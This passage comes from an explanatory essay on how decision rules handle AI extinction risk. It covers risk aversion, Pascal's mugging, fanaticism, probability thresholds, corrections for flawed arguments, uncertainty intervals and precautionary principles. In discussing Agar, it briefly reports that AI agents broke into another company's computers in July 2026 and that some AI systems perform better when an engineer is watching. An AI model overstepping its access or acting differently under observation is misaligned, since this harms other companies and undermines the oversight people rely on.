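| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

When *θ* is 1 or less, more consumption can increase well-being without limit, so enough wealth can compensate for even an enormous risk. When *θ* is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so people already fairly close to it would gain little from becoming a thousand times richer but could still lose everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most studies of individual behaviour, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

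Two people could therefore agree that the risk is 1% and disagree about whether to build the machine. The low figures in the table also depend on how close people already are to the ceiling on well-being. The published results imply that Growiec and Prettner set present consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum for survival, which leaves almost no room for well-being to rise. If the ratio were 100, the acceptable risk under their formula would be about 6% at a *θ* of 1.5, rather than 0.28%.

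Longer lives could also justify more risk. Jones reports that in his earlier work on AI and growth, fairly large risks became worth taking if AI reduced mortality. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way a tenth car does, so this benefit can matter even to people who care little about becoming richer.

To compare a low risk of extinction with the benefits of AI, suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. Delaying it by a year would then result in 6 million more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. That is roughly a fifth of the total risk the superforecasters estimated, but only about a fortieth of the specialists' estimate. The delay is easier to justify if the specialists are right, or if people also count future generations.

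The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Safety researchers might find better methods of control. But *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an argument that faster technological progress can reduce existential risk by bringing safety sooner. A country may be rich enough to be in danger but not yet rich enough to protect itself, and slower growth would keep it there longer. This argument is less persuasive for AI than for asteroids, because the technology that would make people richer is also the source of the danger.

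## Can a probability be too small or too uncertain to count?

Multiplying probability by harm assumes that even a tiny chance should count in proportion to its size, and that somebody knows roughly what the chance is. A critic of the AI entry may object that it is absurd to let a remote possibility of a vast disaster govern a budget, or that nobody has a probability to multiply. These objections need separate answers, because a chance can be tiny but exactly known, like that of winning a lottery, or fairly large but unknown.

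### Pascal hands over his wallet

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with tiny probabilities in a comic dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal replies that a bigger promise is harder to believe.

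The mugger claims, without evidence, to have magic powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then raises his offer to 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the money in Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days minus one, or 99 days. He wants to maximise his expected happiness, so he pays.

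Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism roughly as the view that any guaranteed, finite amount of value is worse than a chance of a large enough amount, however small the chance, provided it is above zero. In the paper's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter. If the research has any chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible, even 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, its expected value is higher.

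Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, adapts Pascal's mugging to human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a plague, and that buying him a pint would pay the overdue electricity bill of the only laboratory with a vaccine. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance of the plague and, if that is true, a 1 in a million chance that the rest of the story is too, so the combined chance is 1 in a quadrillion. With Bostrom's 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Worse, almost any choice, such as where to buy groceries, might slightly change the chance of extinction, so Pascal can never think about anything other than extinction.

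Even if Pascal ignores future people, expected value still favours giving in to the mugger at these odds. At $7 million a life, a 1 in a quadrillion chance of saving the 8.2 billion people now alive is worth about $57, far more than a pint costs. But ignoring future people does stop the mugger from raising the stakes whenever Pascal becomes more sceptical. If Pascal lowers his odds another thousandfold, the chance is worth only about six cents, and he can refuse.

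### Ignoring the smallest chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who maximise expected value without doing this will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

One of his examples is the St Petersburg game. In a version with money, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, so someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. A player who paid $1,000 would lose money in 511 games out of 512. If the player ignores every prize with a chance below one in a million, the expected winnings are only $19.

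Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people sometimes have good grounds for rounding a very small probability down to zero, because their evidence is often too coarse to support it. Pascal, for instance, had no real basis for choosing 1 in 10 quadrillion over a number a million times smaller.

However, whether a risk falls below a threshold depends on how people describe it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. A catalogue could exclude AI in a similar way. If a compiler divided the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI equally among 10,000 detailed scenarios, each would have a chance of about 1 in 2.6 million, and a threshold of one in a million would exclude them all.

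Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, describe a revised rule that ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ones at each end whose combined probability falls below the threshold. Splitting an outcome into pieces then no longer affects what is ignored. But under this rule, helping one person can count for more than helping 10⁸⁰ people, if the chance of helping the one is just above the threshold and the chance of helping the 10⁸⁰ is a trillionth of a per cent below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

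### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Even without a probability threshold, rejecting fanaticism means refusing at least one trade that seems good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying man whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that has a 99.9% probability of working. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, for a ticket that offers 100 years and is 99.9% as likely to work as the one before. After 50,000 such trades, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, and he soon dies.

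Each swap looked like an improvement, but the whole series exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. Anyone who rejects this result must either refuse one of the swaps, turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a swap "timid" and accepting the whole series "reckless".

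Timidity usually requires a ceiling on how good or bad things can get, and a ceiling leads to odd judgements about disasters. Suppose the suffering of 10 billion people is already close to the limit. Then it hardly matters if the number rises to 10⁸⁰, and a chance of preventing that rise could be worth less than an equal chance of giving one person an extra day of enjoyment. A ceiling also makes the value of a decision today depend on how much good or harm has already happened elsewhere. Wilkinson objects that people would have to consider events in ancient Egypt, which they cannot affect.

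Wilkinson therefore accepts fanaticism as the lesser evil. He gives little weight to the feeling that it is absurd, because people judge small chances badly. In one study he cites, jurors found mock evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as persuasive as evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. But Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* favours a middle position, in which a person may decline to rank some of these gambles.

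All of these rules are hard to accept, so philosophers may keep disagreeing for a long time. The compiler of a catalogue can leave the question open only if the catalogue's entries are much more probable than the mugger's story.

### Is one per cent tiny?

The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 260 for extinction by AI is about 38 trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger. Even the 1 in 30 million that college graduates gave when they answered in odds is over 300 million times as high. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the way people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. That usage is too loose, because it would include the argument for buying fire insurance.

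The effect of one person's contribution can be tiny, though. The proposed American programme would spend $400 billion to lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If every dollar reduced the risk equally, a $10,000 donation would have a 1 in 40 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. A donor who ignored chances below one in a billion would keep the money, while a government using the same rule would pay for the whole programme. Forty million such donors could fund it together, yet under the rule none of them would give. This has been compared on the EA Forum with voting, where one ballot hardly ever decides the result but few people conclude that elections don't matter. A catalogue ranks hazards, so the relevant chance is that of the disaster, not the amount by which one reader could reduce it.

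Small contributions may also do harm. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) suggests that Pascal can discount the mugger's reward if keeping his wallet might bring many other rewards that are equally great and equally unlikely. Ord and colleagues similarly say that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it. Balfour's mugger answers that two such chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, which is true but doesn't help someone who can't tell which is larger. A donor to AI safety research could be in this position if they have no idea whether their grant would help people control a dangerous system or help a company build one sooner. The case for the machine entry itself is different because it rests on specific reasons why a powerful machine might act against people, and nobody has offered equally good reasons why listing the danger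 would cause it.

### Batteries, dinosaurs and a morning run

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, thinks people overreact to the unlikely prospect of a hostile machine. He admits that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but he separates unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't, and he thinks controlling AI is the first kind. He compares it to improving an electric car's battery. In early 2016 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge, and engineers who wanted a range of 600 had a good idea of where the improvement would come from. His example of the second kind is fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, which nobody knows how to do.

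His reason is that machines will learn to act in the world gradually. IBM's Watson could name Christchurch in a quiz but could not plan a trip there. He argues that the first machines with goals of their own will be clumsy, so people will notice and correct bad behaviour before the machines become dangerous. Later, many AIs of different abilities will restrain one another. He accepts that a low risk would remain and compares it to a morning run, which briefly raises the chance of a heart attack but is still worth it for most healthy people. Better cancer treatment and other benefits could likewise justify the risk from AI.

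Agar's argument doesn't set a probability below which a risk can be ignored. He weighs a small risk against large benefits, so the result depends on the size of the risk, which he doesn't give. A one-in-a-million chance means about 8,200 expected deaths, which better cancer treatment could easily outweigh. A 3% chance, the specialists' median in 2022, means 246 million expected deaths.

Some of Agar's reasons for thinking the risk low have also held up better than others. There has been a clumsy stage, and people have noticed misbehaviour, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But the agents responsible were already skilled enough to get into another company's computers. He expected programmers to rewrite "any offending lines of code", but today's systems learn their behaviour in training, so there is often no such line to find. Some AI systems also perform better because an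 engineer is watching, unlike a battery.

### One in a billion, if the argument is right

The other doubt is that nobody knows the probability, whatever its size. It applies even to hazards that scientists have calculated carefully, because of the hidden flaws that Ord and colleagues warn about. Their formula for the full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

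Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Making the report's calculation more precise would not reduce that chance.

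The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

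The Brookhaven collider, which Posner worried about, is a closer case. One influential study put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers, one of them Bostrom, noticed a flaw in the argument. The study treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The risk was still very low after the flaw was corrected, but nobody could have known beforehand that the flaw would be harmless.

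Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument could be wrong too. But if a reader gives it only a 10% chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion risk estimate still rises to about one in 10 million. Independent arguments that the risk is small can bring the estimate back down, because they would all have to be wrong at once.

The correction matters most for very low estimates. It could double Ord's one-in-a-million figure for asteroids, but the same small addition would not noticeably change his 10% figure for AI. Greater doubt about the reasoning could raise or lower a high estimate. If an argument for a 10% risk has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk is 0.1% if it is wrong, the combined estimate is about 5%.

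An extremely low estimate for AI has little room to fall, so allowing for error mostly raises it. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure of an argument that puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million, and would otherwise accept the superforecasters' 0.38%. The sceptic's overall figure should be about 1 in 26,000, more than a thousand times higher. At that probability, expected deaths from AI roughly match those from asteroids. To put AI far below asteroids, a sceptic therefore needs both a low estimate and extremely high confidence in it.

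### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks a single probability hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. He imagines that someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and he asks what the chance of rolling a star is.

Judging by the three visible faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6, which Lohn calls "belief". Two faces definitely don't have one, so the probability can be at most 4/6, which is the "plausibility". The gap of 3/6 between them is ignorance about the three hidden faces. Looking at those faces would close the gap, but rolling the die once would not.

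The same method shows that the superforecasters' 0.38% could reflect a little ignorance or a lot. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against, leaving out what is unknown. The rows for AI below therefore all give 0.38%, even though their levels of ignorance differ. Those levels are invented, because the tournament did not ask about them.

| Case | Belief | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
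|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| AI, no ignorance | 0.38% | 99.62% | 0% | 0.38% |
| AI, half ignorance | 0.19% | 49.81% | 50% | 50.19% |
| AI, 90% ignorance | 0.04% | 9.96% | 90% | 90.04% |

A minister who saw only "0.38%" could not tell whether forecasters had strong evidence that AI would not kill everyone or very little evidence either way. Lohn recommends asking experts both how likely the disaster is and how strong the evidence is on each side.

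The extra questions might also show where people disagree. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study, one sceptical and one worried, whose estimates were 0.1% and 25%. Both could have a belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would then think they had a lot of evidence against a catastrophe (49.95%), and the worried group almost none (0.15%). The two groups could stop arguing about how a takeover might happen and examine the reasons for thinking it won't. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups actually held these views, and their stated reasons suggest that they also differed about the evidence in favour.

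Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because both experts give some evidence for a catastrophe and neither gives any against it. If the remainders represent evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another 3%. The same two estimates can therefore produce results about ten times apart, and Lohn acknowledges that such rules sometimes lead to paradoxes.

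Plausibility is also a poor way to rank hazards because it is high for anything people know little about, so an alien invasion might score as high as AI. The pair of numbers is more useful for choosing what to research, since a wide gap between them marks a subject where new evidence could change the ranking.

### Precaution in both directions

Some people would guard against the worst case without estimating how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended one version of this idea and attacked another. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) argues that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. Three of its other points fit AI fairly well: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and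 risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they don't.

But a strict precautionary rule can forbid everything. In its strongest form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects this form because it "leads in no directions at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Applied to AI, the rule would stop companies from building a superintelligence because it might kill everyone. It would also stop governments from blocking those companies, because the superintelligence might have cured a plague that would otherwise kill everyone.

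"Maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, has the same problem. If extinction is possible with or without superintelligence, the worst outcomes are equal and the rule gives no reason to prefer either option. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says the rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but finds it attractive under four conditions. Under two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support removing the worst case, because it is either fairly likely or bad enough to outweigh its low probability. The other two conditions are that nobody can assign probabilities, and that a very bad outcome is more likely than a moderately bad one. The Oxford participants' 2008 answers about AI fit the last condition.

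Sunstein has not settled what to do when probabilities are unknown. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he mentions AI as a possible example and warns that removing the worst case may impose high costs or lose enormous benefits. He describes the essay's ending as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

Sunstein's most practical suggestion for AI is in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm would be irreversible and regulators lack information about it, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, this could be a legal power to inspect and halt the training of a dangerous system, which would cost far less than a permanent ban. Regulators have to secure this option early, because people who have lost control of an AI can no longer use it.

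### Four hazards under each rule

The choice of rule affects the catalogue less than one might expect from the arguments about it. One can illustrate this with the superforecasters' estimates for extinction by AI (0.38%), nuclear war (0.074%) and engineered pathogens (0.01%), and Ord's figure for asteroids (0.0001%).

| Rule | Effect on the list | AI's place |
|---|---|---|
| Count every chance in proportion | keeps all four | first |
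| Ignore chances below 1 in 100,000 | removes asteroids | first |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 1,000 | removes everything except AI | first |
| Allow for a faulty argument, adding one in a million | doubles asteroids, barely changes the rest | first |
| Rank by plausibility | depends on ignorance, which nobody has measured | unknown |
| Rank by the worst case | four-way tie | joint first |

Applying the precautionary rule for catastrophes would mean keeping all four hazards on the list and considering what protection is available against each, without ranking them. A probability threshold would remove AI only if it were higher than about 1 in 260, and it would then remove the other three hazards too.
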